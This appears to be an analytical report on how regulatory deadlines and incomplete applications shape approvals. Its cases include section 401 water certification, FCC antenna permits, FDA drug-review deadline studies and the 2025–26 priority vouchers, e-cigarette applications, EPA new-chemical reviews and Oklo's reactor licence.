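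EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, said that some states had "weaponized" certification to block projects for reasons unrelated to water. Oil & Gas Watch's *Trump Administration limits states' authority to block pipeline construction* (2026) reports that denials are rare, citing a *New York Times* figure that states and tribes sign off on 95 percent of the permits the Army Corps of Engineers approves. It also predicts lawsuits against the rule. The 95 percent figure suggests that states do not routinely refuse certification, but it does not show how long applicants waited or how many gave up.

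### Antenna permits: an early reset and a later pause

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits how long cities and counties may take to decide on permits for wireless antennas. Its 2018 rules specify how an incomplete application affects the review clock.

| Application | Days to decide | If the filing is incomplete | City must object by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small antenna on an existing structure | 60 | Clock restarts | Day 10 |
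| Small antenna on a new structure | 90 | Clock restarts | Day 10 |
| Larger equipment on an existing structure | 90 | Clock pauses | Day 30 |
| Larger equipment on a new structure | 150 | Clock pauses | Day 30 |

The city must name the missing item and the rule that requires it. The objection that triggers a restart must come by day 10, so a restart adds at most ten days to the reviewer's time. If a city objects on day 9 to an application with a 60-day limit and the company answers on day 20, the decision is due on day 80, compared with day 71 under a pause. If the answer is still inadequate, the city has another ten days to say so. That second notice only pauses the clock and can only cover items from the first. A city that discovers a new gap on day 55 can ask about it, but the clock keeps running.

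A city and a company may agree in writing to a different schedule, but section 401 forbids such agreements beyond one year. If the city misses the date, the company can sue, and the court starts by presuming that the city has broken the law. Only modest changes to existing sites, which Congress told local governments in 2012 to approve, can be approved by default. Even then, the company must first notify the city in writing.

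### California's Permit Streamlining Act

California's Permit Streamlining Act of 1977 limits how long an agency can take to check that a development permit application is complete, as well as how long it can take to decide on it. The agency has 30 days to tell the applicant in writing whether the application is complete and, if not, what is missing. If the agency does not respond in time, the application counts as complete. Each resubmission starts another 30 days.

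The deadline for the permit decision itself usually runs from the end of environmental review. The agency has 60 days after it finds that a project is exempt or will have no significant effect, and up to 180 days after it certifies a full environmental report, with shorter periods for many housing projects. If the agency misses the deadline, the permit counts as approved, but only if the public has received the legally required notice. The applicant can give that notice itself, but it must announce that the permit will be approved unless the agency acts within 60 days, which gives the agency that much more time to refuse.

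Land-use lawyers regard approval by default under the Act as rare. This is an impression rather than a count, but the Act's design makes it plausible. The final clock doesn't start until the agency finishes its environmental review, and a developer may hesitate to force a permit out of a city whose cooperation it will need for the next one.

California's environmental law causes opposite problems under the two statutes. Section 401's one-year federal limit runs even while the environmental study is unfinished, so if the study isn't ready in time, the water board must deny certification or lose its power to decide. The Streamlining Act's clock doesn't start until the study is finished, so its deadline may never arrive.

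### How often it happens

The Klamath settlement, the Yuba emails and Morrisville's internal correspondence show how a reset works and what each side wanted from it, but they are poor evidence of how common resets are. A dispute over the clock reaches a court only if somebody objects, and an applicant and a state that both want the delay have no reason to object. *Hoopa Valley* reached court because a tribe outside the deal was willing to sue. Most of the later disputes arose when applicants saw a chance to escape conditions.

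Among these rulings, the D.C. Circuit's comes closest to giving a count. It reported that 27 of the 43 licence applications before FERC were waiting for a state's certification when the parties filed their briefs, and four of those had been waiting for more than a decade. These figures cover one federal agency at one time, and they don't distinguish states that were stalling from applicants who hadn't finished their studies or were in no hurry.

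## Studies of deadlines at the FDA and the patent office

The disputes over water certificates show how a few applicants and agencies used a review clock, but they can't show whether deadlines make decisions worse. The FDA is the best place to study that question. It had no binding time limit in the two decades before the 1992 user-fee Act, so researchers can compare its behaviour before and after the Act and check which drugs later had safety problems.

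### Approvals in the last two months

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that, after 1992, drug approvals bunched in the two months before the FDA's review deadline. The odds that a drug approved in those months would later be withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high as for drugs approved at other times. The odds of a new boxed warning, the most prominent warning on a US drug label, were 4.4 times as high. If 2 in 100 drugs approved at other times were withdrawn for safety reasons, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10 in 100 of those approved near the deadline were withdrawn.

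Three FDA officials, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, challenged the study's data and coding in a letter to the same journal that year. Withdrawals are so rare that reclassifying two or three drugs could change the result. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reanalysed their data and stood by their conclusion.

Carpenter and colleagues returned to the subject in 2012 with more years of data. From the approval dates of 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, they first estimated how likely FDA was, in each month of review, to approve a drug still under review. For priority drugs with a six-month deadline, the estimated likelihood of approval in the sixth month was about eight times that in the fourth and twelve times that in the eighth. Before 1992, the estimate for the sixth month had been lower than for either of those months.

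Standard drugs offer a better test, because Congress moved their deadline. Under the 12-month limit, the estimate was 11.7 for month 12 and 0.4 for month 10. Under the 10-month limit that followed in 1997, month 10 rose to 7.8 and month 12 fell to 3.8. The peak moved with the deadline, although the contrast with the months just after the new deadline was not statistically significant. This is strong evidence that deadlines affect when the FDA approves drugs, since it's hard to see why the drugs would have become ready two months earlier.

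Smaller peaks in approvals also appear three months after the deadline, at month nine for priority drugs and month 13 for standard drugs under the ten-month limit. These peaks are consistent with the three-month extension that FDA can take after a major amendment. If extensions explain the peaks, some drugs that the study counts as approved "at other times" were also approved under deadline pressure, which would tend to hide part of any effect on safety.

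The researchers compared the safety of 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, adjusting for the disease, the year of submission, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's past approvals. The table shows their results beside the 2008 results, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. The intervals for the later results are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

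| Later problem | Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008 | Carpenter and colleagues, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety | 5.5 (1.3 to 27.8) | 6.9 (1.5 to 32) |
| New boxed warning | 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5) | 3.3 (1.2 to 8.7) |
| A dosage form discontinued | 3.3 (1.5 to 7.5) | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.9) |

The later study counted safety alerts for 247 of the drugs and found them about 1.7 times as frequent for those approved near the deadline. The intervals for withdrawals are so wide that the true effect could be modest or very large. The effect for discontinued dosage forms, which often reflect weak sales rather than danger, shrank by more than half on the log scale and is no longer statistically significant.

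The 2012 paper shares a lead author and many of the same drugs with the first, so it is not an independent replication. The criticisms are not independent of each other either. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) cites a 2017 paper by Schick and colleagues as further evidence against the finding, but two of that paper's authors, Lanthier and Nardinelli, had also signed the FDA letter. The evidence for bunching looks solid. The safety effect is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

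### Hurried reviews or harder files

A deadline could make a drug more dangerous without changing whether the FDA approves it. The agency approves a drug at particular doses, for particular patients and with particular warnings, and it settles much of this at the end of the review. A reviewer in a hurry might allow too high a dose or miss a dangerous interaction with another medicine. The reviewer might also be tempted to approve a drug and ask the company to study an unresolved risk once it is on sale.

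In a 2003 survey by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, FDA staff worried that deadlines left too little time to debate applications. The inspectors warned of a rush to finish labels at the end of the process. Both staff and inspectors thought that deadlines made it harder to consult outside experts.

Carpenter and colleagues looked for signs of this in FDA's use of advisory committees, the panels of outside experts it can consult about a difficult drug. Among drugs approved between 1986 and 2006, those subject to deadlines were significantly less likely to have gone before a committee. The panels discussed labels at all 26 of the 2008 meetings on new drugs that the researchers sampled, and the discussion was cursory at only two.

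If deadline pressure explains why drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline are more dangerous, committee reviews should be rarest for those drugs. They were less common, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two models. There is decent evidence that the FDA consulted outsiders less often after 1992, but weaker evidence that this explains the later safety problems.

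Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review. Reviewers would approve the easy ones early and still be evaluating the rest when the deadline arrived. Those remaining drugs would have caused more problems whenever the FDA approved them.

Drugs approved after the deadline can help separate the two explanations. Harvard Gazette's *FDA deadlines may compromise drug safety by rushing approvals* describes a 2008 comparison in which drugs approved in the months after the deadline had fewer problems than those approved just before it. If difficulty alone explained the problems, the drugs approved after the deadline should have had the most, since they took longest.

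This counts against the simplest version of the alternative, but it isn't conclusive. Many drugs miss the first deadline because the FDA sent them back for the company to fix something, so they reach the market with more evidence or a better label than they had at first. The comparison may therefore show the value of a second round of review rather than what would have happened to the same drugs without a deadline.

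The researchers also matched each drug approved near the deadline with similar drugs approved at other times. This controls only for differences they could measure. They accept that they can't rule out that reviewers had doubts about a drug that weren't reflected in its disease category or priority status.

All of this evidence concerns drugs that the FDA approved. Carpenter and colleagues left out drugs that weren't approved, partly because the FDA's data on them were patchy. These studies therefore can't show whether deadlines also lead reviewers to send back good drugs in a hurry, which would meet the time goal just as well. That is the more important error for anyone worried about hidden vetoes.

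### December, month-ends and holidays

Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern around dates that have no legal significance. They collected 3,312 US approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea up to 2014. December accounted for 15 percent of approvals in the US and 21 percent elsewhere, compared with about 8 percent if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also rose by about half in the last ten days of each month.

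US approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving, while those in other countries did not. Approvals in China, Japan and South Korea rose before Lunar New Year, but not those in the US or Europe. Official targets can't easily explain these increases, because the countries have different review periods and the FDA reports its output for a year that ends in September. The authors think reviewers like to finish pending work before a break.

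For foreign approvals, the researchers used the date when a commercial database first listed a drug as registered or launched, so some of the December surge abroad may reflect when companies began selling drugs rather than when regulators approved them. The US dates come from the FDA and don't have this problem.

Drugs approved in December later had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved in other months of the same year. The estimate was similar in the US and Europe, though the US estimate fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. In the US, drugs approved in December also had about 10 percent more reports each when that month's share of the year's approvals was 9 percentage points higher.

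This study is better than the deadline studies at addressing the possibility that the results reflect harder applications. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, either in their chemistry or in how they acted on the body. The US results also held after adjusting for priority status and for how many people used the drug. Adjusting for use matters because a popular drug will collect more adverse-event reports even if it is safe.

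The researchers then checked whether companies were timing their applications to get a lenient December review. They worked out when FDA's decision on each US drug was due. Drugs with decisions due in December had no more adverse effects than others. The excess appeared only among drugs that FDA approved in December, which suggests that the timing of the decision mattered more than the timing of the application.

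Their estimate of the resulting deaths is much less certain. It starts with 77 December approvals a year in the US and Europe and about 1,200 adverse reports per drug. A 20 percent increase adds roughly 18,500 reports, and since 7.6 percent of US reports involve a death, that comes to about 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions raise the figure to 9,000. But a report records only a suspicion that a drug caused harm, and many cases are never reported. If the effect is real, the calculation gives a sense of its scale, not a count of victims.

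The paper also acknowledges that if regulators are usually too cautious, a laxer December review could bring patients useful drugs sooner. Even then, relaxing the standard only in December would be odd. The authors suggest limiting approvals in any month to twice the average of the previous 11 months, or reviewing rushed approvals again in January. Either remedy would delay some good drugs, and a monthly limit would also create a new queue.

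### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The US patent office provides a cleaner test of what happens when reviewers have less time. Examiners get a set number of hours per application, about 19 on average. Each promotion cuts that time by 10 to 15 percent, so the most senior examiners have about half as long as the most junior.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions. After each cut in hours, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. The extra patents also appeared to be weaker than average. Because the study compares each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, the results aren't explained by some examiners being naturally more generous than others.

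More importantly, promoted examiners also have more experience. Written Description (2014), a patent-law blog, notes that Lemley and Sampat had already found that experienced examiners grant more patents. But experience builds up gradually, while the hours allotted per application fall at each promotion, so a change in behaviour right after a promotion is easier to explain by the lost time. A promotion may also bring more independence, and that effect is harder to separate from the effect of having fewer hours.

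Haste leads to approval at the patent office because the office presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who wants to reject it has to find a reason and write it down. Frakes and Wasserman argue that an examiner who runs out of time will grant some applications that should be rejected. In drug review, by contrast, the company must show that its product is safe and effective, so on legal grounds alone a hurried reviewer ought to refuse more often.

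Cohen and colleagues suggest reasons the FDA may lean towards approval anyway. It approves about 60 percent of the applications it receives, and the public and Congress judge it partly by how many drugs it approves. Companies and patients complain about a refusal immediately, while harm from an approved drug takes longer to appear. If that's right, the effect of time pressure depends on which decision is easier to make and defend. An office that takes more blame for approvals than for refusals could respond to the same deadline by sending applications back.

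*What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) reports that examiners who got extra time for important cases didn't do more work, and instead pasted in work from earlier cases. A longer deadline therefore won't necessarily produce a better review. This is consistent with the promotion study, since cutting a reviewer's hours can do damage even if adding hours does little good. The paper recommends a separate, more intensive process for drug patents.

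### What patients gained from faster reviews

One argument for deadlines is that reviews used to be slow. The General Accounting Office (2002), Congress's auditor, found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. A patient with a disease that no existing drug could treat might die waiting an extra 13 months for a new one.

Not all of that gain came from the deadlines, because the user fees also paid for more reviewers. Staff at FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. Comparing review times before and after 1992 therefore measures the combined effect of the money and the deadlines. The bunching studies come closer to isolating the effect of the deadlines, but they provide little evidence on the benefits of speed.

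Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, tried to measure benefits and harms in the same unit, years of life. They estimated that companies and patients gained $14 billion to $31 billion from having drugs on sale earlier, which they treated as equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They compared this with a loss of at most 56,000 life-years from drugs that the FDA reviewed under the Act and that later left the market for safety reasons.

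By these estimates the Act did far more good than harm, even with a deliberately high estimate of harm that included some drugs that would have reached the market anyway. But the two estimates measure different things. The benefit is an economic value converted into life-years at $100,000 each, so it depends on what people and insurers paid for drugs rather than on how much longer patients lived. The estimate of harm covers only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, not those that stayed on sale with a dangerous dose or a late warning.

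*The Risk We Bear* (Olson, 2008) examined safety more broadly and found that faster reviews were associated with more serious adverse reactions, including hospitalisations and deaths. *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (Grabowski and Wang, 2008) found no such link. Both studies relied on adverse-event reports, which have the weaknesses already described.

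It's quite possible that the Act saved lives overall and that FDA still approved some drugs too hastily near the deadline. A deadline can shorten a long queue, which helps nearly everyone, and also distort the last few weeks of each review. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette that he and his 2008 coauthors weren't arguing for abandoning deadlines, and suggested that steadier growth in FDA's resources and a more flexible process might do better. Patients would then still get most of the benefit of faster reviews, without the rushed decisions at the end, as long as Congress kept funding that growth.

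### The priority vouchers of 2025 and 2026

FDA has since tried a much tighter limit. In June 2025, Commissioner Marty Makary announced a pilot programme of national priority vouchers, with decisions promised in one to two months instead of 10 to 12. A drug could qualify by meeting one of five priorities, including affordability and US manufacturing (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). Companies could send in parts of an application as they finished them, and a panel of senior officials would discuss the reviewers' findings. HHS, FDA's parent department, described a one-day meeting modelled on how hospital specialists discuss a cancer case.

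The FDA issued the first nine vouchers in October 2025. By January 2026 there were 18, and reviewers had delayed at least four decisions, according to internal documents seen by Reuters.

| Drug | Earlier target | New target or delay | Reported concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tzield, for type 1 diabetes | 21 November 2025 | More than a month late | A death and other serious adverse events |
| Bitopertin, for a rare blood disorder | Late January 2026 | 10 February 2026 | Trial measures and possible abuse |
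| Zongertinib, for lung cancer | Not reported | Mid-February 2026 | None reported |
| Orforglipron, a weight-loss pill | 28 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | None reported |

BioSpace also reports the orforglipron dates. Two regulatory experts told Reuters they found the delays reassuring because they showed that the FDA was still willing to stop and check. A missed target is weak evidence of failure when the target was unrealistic and the reviewer has found a death the drug may have caused. The new deadlines were also easier to move than the ordinary ones, since no law set them and the FDA had promised them to only a few companies.

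One dispute was over when the clock should start. Executives at Eli Lilly, the maker of orforglipron, initially told FDA that they expected approval within two months, according to the Associated Press (2026), which left no time for the usual 60-day completeness check. Lilly asked FDA to finish the check in one week, and they agreed on two. One person involved said that important data on the drug's chemistry seemed to be missing, and that a senior official told reviewers they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound.

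The company was in a hurry, and the completeness check was a safeguard against a review without all the data, though such checks can also be an excuse for delay. If the account is accurate, the short deadline put pressure on reviewers to begin without data they still needed. A spokesperson for HHS declined to discuss the application and said that reviewers could adjust timelines as needed.

Staff also disagreed about who should make the decisions. Senior leaders voted on approvals, while the scientists who had reviewed the data did not. The Associated Press reports that two high-ranking officials declined to sign off on approvals under the programme after questions arose about whether it was legal. The drug centre had meanwhile lost a fifth of its staff in a year. When Congress tightened review deadlines in the 1990s, the FDA also got money for more reviewers, but this time it was trying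 to review drugs several times faster with fewer people.

The vouchers also drew complaints of favouritism. Some accompanied deals with companies to lower their prices, and staff rushed to prepare two of them in time for a presidential news conference. HHS maintained that a senior committee evaluated the requests and that the reviews met a high scientific standard. At a conference in June 2026, Peter Stein, former head of FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the one- to two-month timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA: Former OND head criticizes CNPV program*.

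The programme did make some reviews much faster. McGovern, citing a Reuters investigation, reports that by November 2026 FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers, several of them at least eight months sooner than expected. A review that normally takes 10 to 12 months would still take two to four months after saving eight, so even some of these faster reviews may have missed the original promise. One of the 12, a pancreatic cancer drug, took about as long as other breakthrough cancer drugs do under FDA's existing procedures, so the voucher may have saved little time.

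These results don't show that the FDA could review most drugs this quickly. Staff told the Associated Press that, at least in the early rounds, they had deliberately nominated drugs they could vet fast. Giving one drug extra attention also takes reviewers away from others. CSPI (2026), a consumer group, points to a 2016 report by government auditors that described workload problems from an earlier voucher scheme for children's diseases. Delays to drugs without vouchers could offset part of the gain, but nobody appears to have measured them.

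It is too early to judge safety. CSPI cites research in which drugs approved through FDA's older expedited programmes between 1997 and 2014 had a 38 percent higher rate of later safety changes to their labels. Besides offering faster review, those programmes often accept less evidence, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of speed. Counting withdrawals will help little for years, because they are so rare that a group of 12 drugs could easily have none even if hurried reviews had doubled the risk.

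Makary left in May 2026, and FDA has awarded no vouchers since. Reuters reported on November 12 that the agency had shelved the programme. HHS denied this, saying that the pilot was continuing while FDA studied comments from a public hearing in June. Career scientists have taken back control of the timetable for the nine drugs still in the programme. According to one source in McGovern's account, FDA leaders have told companies that applications for vouchers will stay open but won't move forward. A company whose application is left open has no voucher and no refusal to contest, though it can still submit its drug for ordinary review.

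## Agency records on incomplete and repeated applications

Many applications stall because the regulator finds something missing. Whether that amounts to a hidden veto depends on what is missing, which agencies' records of refusals, withdrawals and repeat filings partly show. In drug review, the gap is usually in the science. But for e-cigarettes and new chemicals, procedure has stopped far more products than formal decisions against them have.

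### Why drug applications fail the first time

*Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval of Initial Applications for New Drugs* (Sacks et al., 2014) covers 302 applications submitted from 2000 to 2012. FDA approved half of them in the first review cycle. It approved another 71 after at least one resubmission, a median of 435 days after the first failure. That delay includes the company's time to fix the problem as well as FDA's second review. The remaining 80 drugs still had no approval when the study ended.

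Most of the problems concerned evidence. In 16 percent of the first failures, FDA was unsure that the company had chosen the right dose, and in 13 percent the trials had measured something that didn't adequately reflect a benefit to patients. Doubts about whether the drug worked affected 76 percent of the drugs that were never approved and 39 percent of those approved later, while safety problems were about equally common in both groups.

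FDA's reasons for finding an application too incomplete to review are mostly scientific. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 letters in which FDA declined to begin a review. The letters gave 644 reasons, of which 84.5 percent were scientific deficiencies, leaving about 100 of other kinds. Since a typical letter gave about six reasons, these totals don't show whether FDA ever turned away an application on formalities alone.

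Paperwork and manufacturing matter more for generic drugs, whose active ingredients FDA already knows. *An Evaluation of US Food and Drug Administration's Program* covers 260 applications, many of them for generics, to register HIV drugs for use in poorer countries. FDA sent at least one complete response letter to 37 percent of the applicants. Manufacturing and chemistry accounted for 44 percent of the reasons FDA gave in these letters, labelling for 23 percent and factory inspections for 20 percent.

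### What companies disclose and what FDA now publishes

Until 2025, outsiders usually learned about a failed drug application from the company, which had an incentive to play down the problem. Lurie and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of Content of FDA Letters Not Approving Applications for New Drugs and Associated Public Announcements from Sponsors*, checked 61 complete response letters against the companies' press releases. Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and the releases for another 13 matched nothing in the letters. Companies disclosed 14 percent of FDA's points. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one company mentioned this.

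A company's claim that its application was refused over paperwork is unreliable. FDA asked for a new safety or efficacy trial in 32 of Lurie's 61 letters, and companies failed to disclose that request 13 times. ConsultantLive's *FDA Publishes CRLs for Past Drug Biological Product Applications* reports that FDA cited this rate of about 40 percent when it began publishing the letters. Companies disclose failing the completeness check even less often. Chahal and colleagues found that they disclosed only 16 of the 103 refusals to file. However, eight of Lurie's 61 letters raised no safety or efficacy problem, so some drugs do fail on other grounds, such as manufacturing.

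FDA staff led all three of these studies of new-drug applications because outsiders couldn't see most of the letters. This meant that staff were judging whether their own agency's objections were substantial. Publishing the letters lets others check those judgments. In July 2025, FDA released more than 200 complete response letters, but Wicks and Butler (2025) point out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* that all of them were for products FDA later approved, and that most were already public.

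The second release, in September 2025, was more useful. *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) reports that it contained 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications, and that FDA promised to publish new letters promptly from then on. Any hidden vetoes would be among the abandoned applications, so a collection limited to applications that were eventually approved could not reveal them. The published letters still aren't a representative sample, because FDA chooses which batches of older letters to add to its *Complete Response Letters* database.

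In Canada, the withdrawal of a drug application can conceal a refusal. The drug regulator considered 272 new active substances from December 2015 to the end of 2022 and approved 257. *New drug submissions in Canada* reports that companies withdrew their applications for 13 of the other 15. In 11 cases the regulator had already found deficiencies that would have ruled out approval, but it usually published few details or none. The companies presumably knew why they had failed, so these weren't hidden vetoes, but doctors and rival companies learned little from them.

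### Millions of e-cigarette applications

E-cigarette makers also need FDA's permission. They must show that selling a product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health", taking into account smokers who might quit and non-smokers who might start. FDA's *Tobacco Product Applications* describes two checks that come before the full scientific review, called acceptance and filing. The first covers basic administrative requirements, and the second is for finding missing scientific information.

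Up to September 2020, FDA stopped nearly all applications at the acceptance and filing checks. Its *Actions on Tobacco Product Marketing Applications* lists 518 refusals to accept an application and 226 refusals to file one, compared with 14 authorisations and six denials.

The number of applications then rose sharply, because a court had ordered the makers of many products already on sale to apply by September 9, 2020. By March 2023, companies had applied for nearly 26 million products. FDA (2023) reported that it had dealt with more than 99 percent of them and had authorised 23 new e-cigarette products and devices.

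That is about one authorisation per million products, but the ratio is misleading because every combination of flavour, nicotine strength and bottle size can count as a separate product. One rejected application from an e-liquid company covered about 17 million products, according to CSP Daily News' *FDA Reviews 99% of Tobacco Applications*. FDA also refused to file another company's applications for 4.5 million products because they lacked an adequate environmental assessment. Together, the two companies' applications covered more than four-fifths of all the products.

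The rules required an environmental assessment in advance, although one would hardly have changed FDA's view of how the liquids affect people's lungs. A company that applies for 4.5 million products at once can't expect much sympathy for leaving it out.

In August 2021, FDA began denying applications based on their evidence. Within weeks it had denied applications for more than 946,000 products, according to *FDA Makes Significant Progress in Science-Based, Public Health Application Review* (Woodcock and Zeller, 2021). FDA's *Tobacco Regulation Activities* gives the figures for fiscal year 2025, which ended that September.

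| E-cigarette products, fiscal year 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Received | 24,766 |
| Accepted for review | 15,666 |
| Refused at the filing check | 37 |
| Withdrawn | 156 |
| Denied | 187,071 |
| Authorised | 5 |
| Pending | 145,566 |

Most of the denials must concern applications from earlier years, since FDA denied far more products than it received applications for. It sent no deficiency letters about e-cigarettes that year, so any applicant that had a chance to fill gaps before being denied must have had that chance earlier. The figures understate how many applications failed on paperwork, because they leave out submissions that FDA couldn't process, such as those on the wrong form.

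Several companies complained that FDA had changed its evidence requirements after they applied. FDA's guidance had suggested that long-term studies might not be necessary. FDA then denied applications for flavoured products when they lacked strong evidence that the products helped smokers more than tobacco-flavoured ones. In January 2024 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, agreed with two of the companies and accused FDA of sending them on a "wild goose chase".

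The Supreme Court unanimously threw out that ruling in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). It found the denials consistent enough with the guidance, in which FDA had never promised to accept weaker evidence. But it told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider whether FDA's failure to review the companies' plans for keeping the products away from young people mattered, since FDA had called such plans critical. A requirement can be consistent enough to survive in court and still leave applicants unsure how much evidence they need.

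### New chemicals and the voluntary pause

A company that wants to make a new chemical in the United States must notify EPA, which has 90 days to review the risks. Before 2016, the company could start production after 90 days unless EPA intervened. In 2016, Congress began requiring a formal decision on every new chemical, so a chemical now stays off the market until EPA decides. EPA had previously made such decisions on only about a fifth of submissions, and its workload rose about fivefold.

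Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office, measured the result. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) gives these figures for the standard notices that companies file before making a new chemical:

| Year review ended | Within 90 days | More than 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7% | 53% |
| 2018 | 3% | 89% |
| 2019 | 14% | 69% |
| 2020 | 8% | 70% |
| 2021 | 6% | 71% |
| 2022 (to May) | 0% | 90% |

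EPA officials told GAO that they did not think the agency had missed its deadlines. Under EPA's rules, a company may voluntarily suspend the review period, and EPA had obtained a suspension in almost every case. When EPA searched six years of records for late decisions without a suspension, it found 22, which it said were probably due to data-entry errors.

EPA can also extend a review by up to 90 days for good cause, but it must publish its reasons, and a court can review the extension. According to GAO, EPA had used this power only once since 2016, because of a government shutdown. A suspension needs only the company's agreement, and a company has good reason to agree if it would otherwise get a decision based on a file that EPA considers unfinished. It is hard to know how voluntary the agreement is, as it was with the dam owners who withdrew and refiled their requests for state water certificates.

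EPA almost never blocks a chemical outright. Its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* lists 2,267 reviews completed from June 2016 to April 2025. Of these, 777 ended in permission without restrictions and 1,001 in permission with restrictions. Only 23 ended in a ban or an order not to sell until the company had done more testing, and a court later struck down nine of those orders. Companies withdrew the other 466, about 20 times the number blocked, and EPA counts these as completed reviews. Some withdrawals probably avoided a refusal, while others may reflect a lost customer or a change of plan, but the totals don't separate them.

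Applicants cause some of the delay. Of 427 notices under review in April 2025, 81 were waiting for the company to sign an order and 55 for it to supply more information. EPA told GAO that late or missing information often forces it to redo a risk assessment, which can add months. But the agency hadn't updated its rules after 2016 to clarify what data companies should send, and in June 2022 its new-chemicals division had only two human health assessors. According to Rizzuto, in *Trump’s EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*, staff also typically finished their review before speaking to an applicant, even about what looked like a typing error. They have since begun asking earlier.

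The backlog was still 571 submissions on June 1, 2026, down from 584 in January, according to *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) reports that in late May, 416 of the 453 new chemicals under review had passed the 90-day mark and 307 had waited more than a year. The Council lobbies for chemical makers, but its account is similar to GAO's.

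The Council also notes that companies have filed fewer notices since 2016, and it links this to uncertainty about review times. If that's right, delay is deterring some firms from filing at all. EPA's table does show far fewer notices, but the sharpest fall came later, from 413 in fiscal year 2018 to 202 in fiscal year 2019. EPA issued a new fee rule in October 2018, at the start of fiscal year 2019. Higher fees could explain much of the drop, but the totals don't show how much was due to fees and how much to slow reviews.

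### Generic drugs and the race to file first

For some generic drugs, filing early is worth a great deal of money. Under a 1984 law, the first company to file a generic application that challenges the brand's patent can earn 180 days during which FDA may not approve later challengers' applications. The reward depends on who files first rather than on whose application is ready first. FDA noted in 2003 that companies' representatives had camped outside one of its buildings, in at least one case for more than three weeks. It responded by letting companies that filed on the first day share the 180-day period.

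This tempts companies to file an incomplete application and fix it later. To counter that, the law now gives first place only to an application that is "substantially complete". It can also take away a company's exclusive period if the company doesn't get at least tentative approval within 30 months, unless the delay came from a change in the approval requirements after it filed.

These safeguards can fail. In 2008, FDA gave the Indian company Ranbaxy tentative approvals that let it keep first place for generic versions of the heartburn drug Nexium and the antiviral Valcyte. FDA rescinded them in November 2014, saying it had granted them by mistake when Ranbaxy's factories did not meet manufacturing standards. A federal court upheld the decision the next year. Ranbaxy had held its place for six years with applications that should not have qualified. But much of the blame lies with FDA, and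 the dispute doesn't establish that Ranbaxy filed early to hold a place. There seems to be no public count of how many generic applications are placeholders.

### Oklo's reactor

In March 2020 the start-up Oklo applied for a licence to build Aurora, a 1.5-megawatt nuclear reactor, in Idaho. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted the application that June even though it had already identified gaps. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC denies Oklo licence application*, the NRC used a new two-step process so that Oklo could fill the gaps before the agency set a review schedule.

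The NRC and Oklo went through three rounds of questions about the worst accident the reactor might plausibly suffer, according to Energy Central (2022). Oklo sent new reports in July 2021 and supplemented them in October. In January 2022, almost 22 months after Oklo applied, the NRC denied the application without prejudice for lack of information on several key topics (NRC, 2022).

The NRC denied Oklo's application without judging whether the design was safe. Still, this was not a hidden veto, because an accident analysis is central to the case for a reactor, and the NRC gave Oklo a dated denial with reasons, a right to request a hearing and an invitation to reapply.

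POWER's *NRC Dismisses Application for Oklo Advanced Nuclear Reactor* (2022) reports that Oklo said it was eager to keep working with the agency. Oklo had some grounds to complain about timing. NRC's *Combined License Application Documents for Aurora* dates the agency's findings on the October reports to January 6, 2022, the same day as the denial, so Oklo had no chance to respond to them within that application. There was also little precedent for how much analysis was enough, because the NRC had written most of its rules for large water-cooled reactors.

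The company then prepared a new application for a far larger version of Aurora. In July 2025, the NRC finished a readiness check on the first part of the application. The next month, the Department of Energy chose Oklo for a pilot programme in which the department, not the NRC, authorises reactors.

### Telling strategy from ordinary error

Three questions can help separate strategic incompleteness from an honest mistake: who gains from the delay, whether the applicant could have known the standard when it filed, and whether the same gap keeps coming back.

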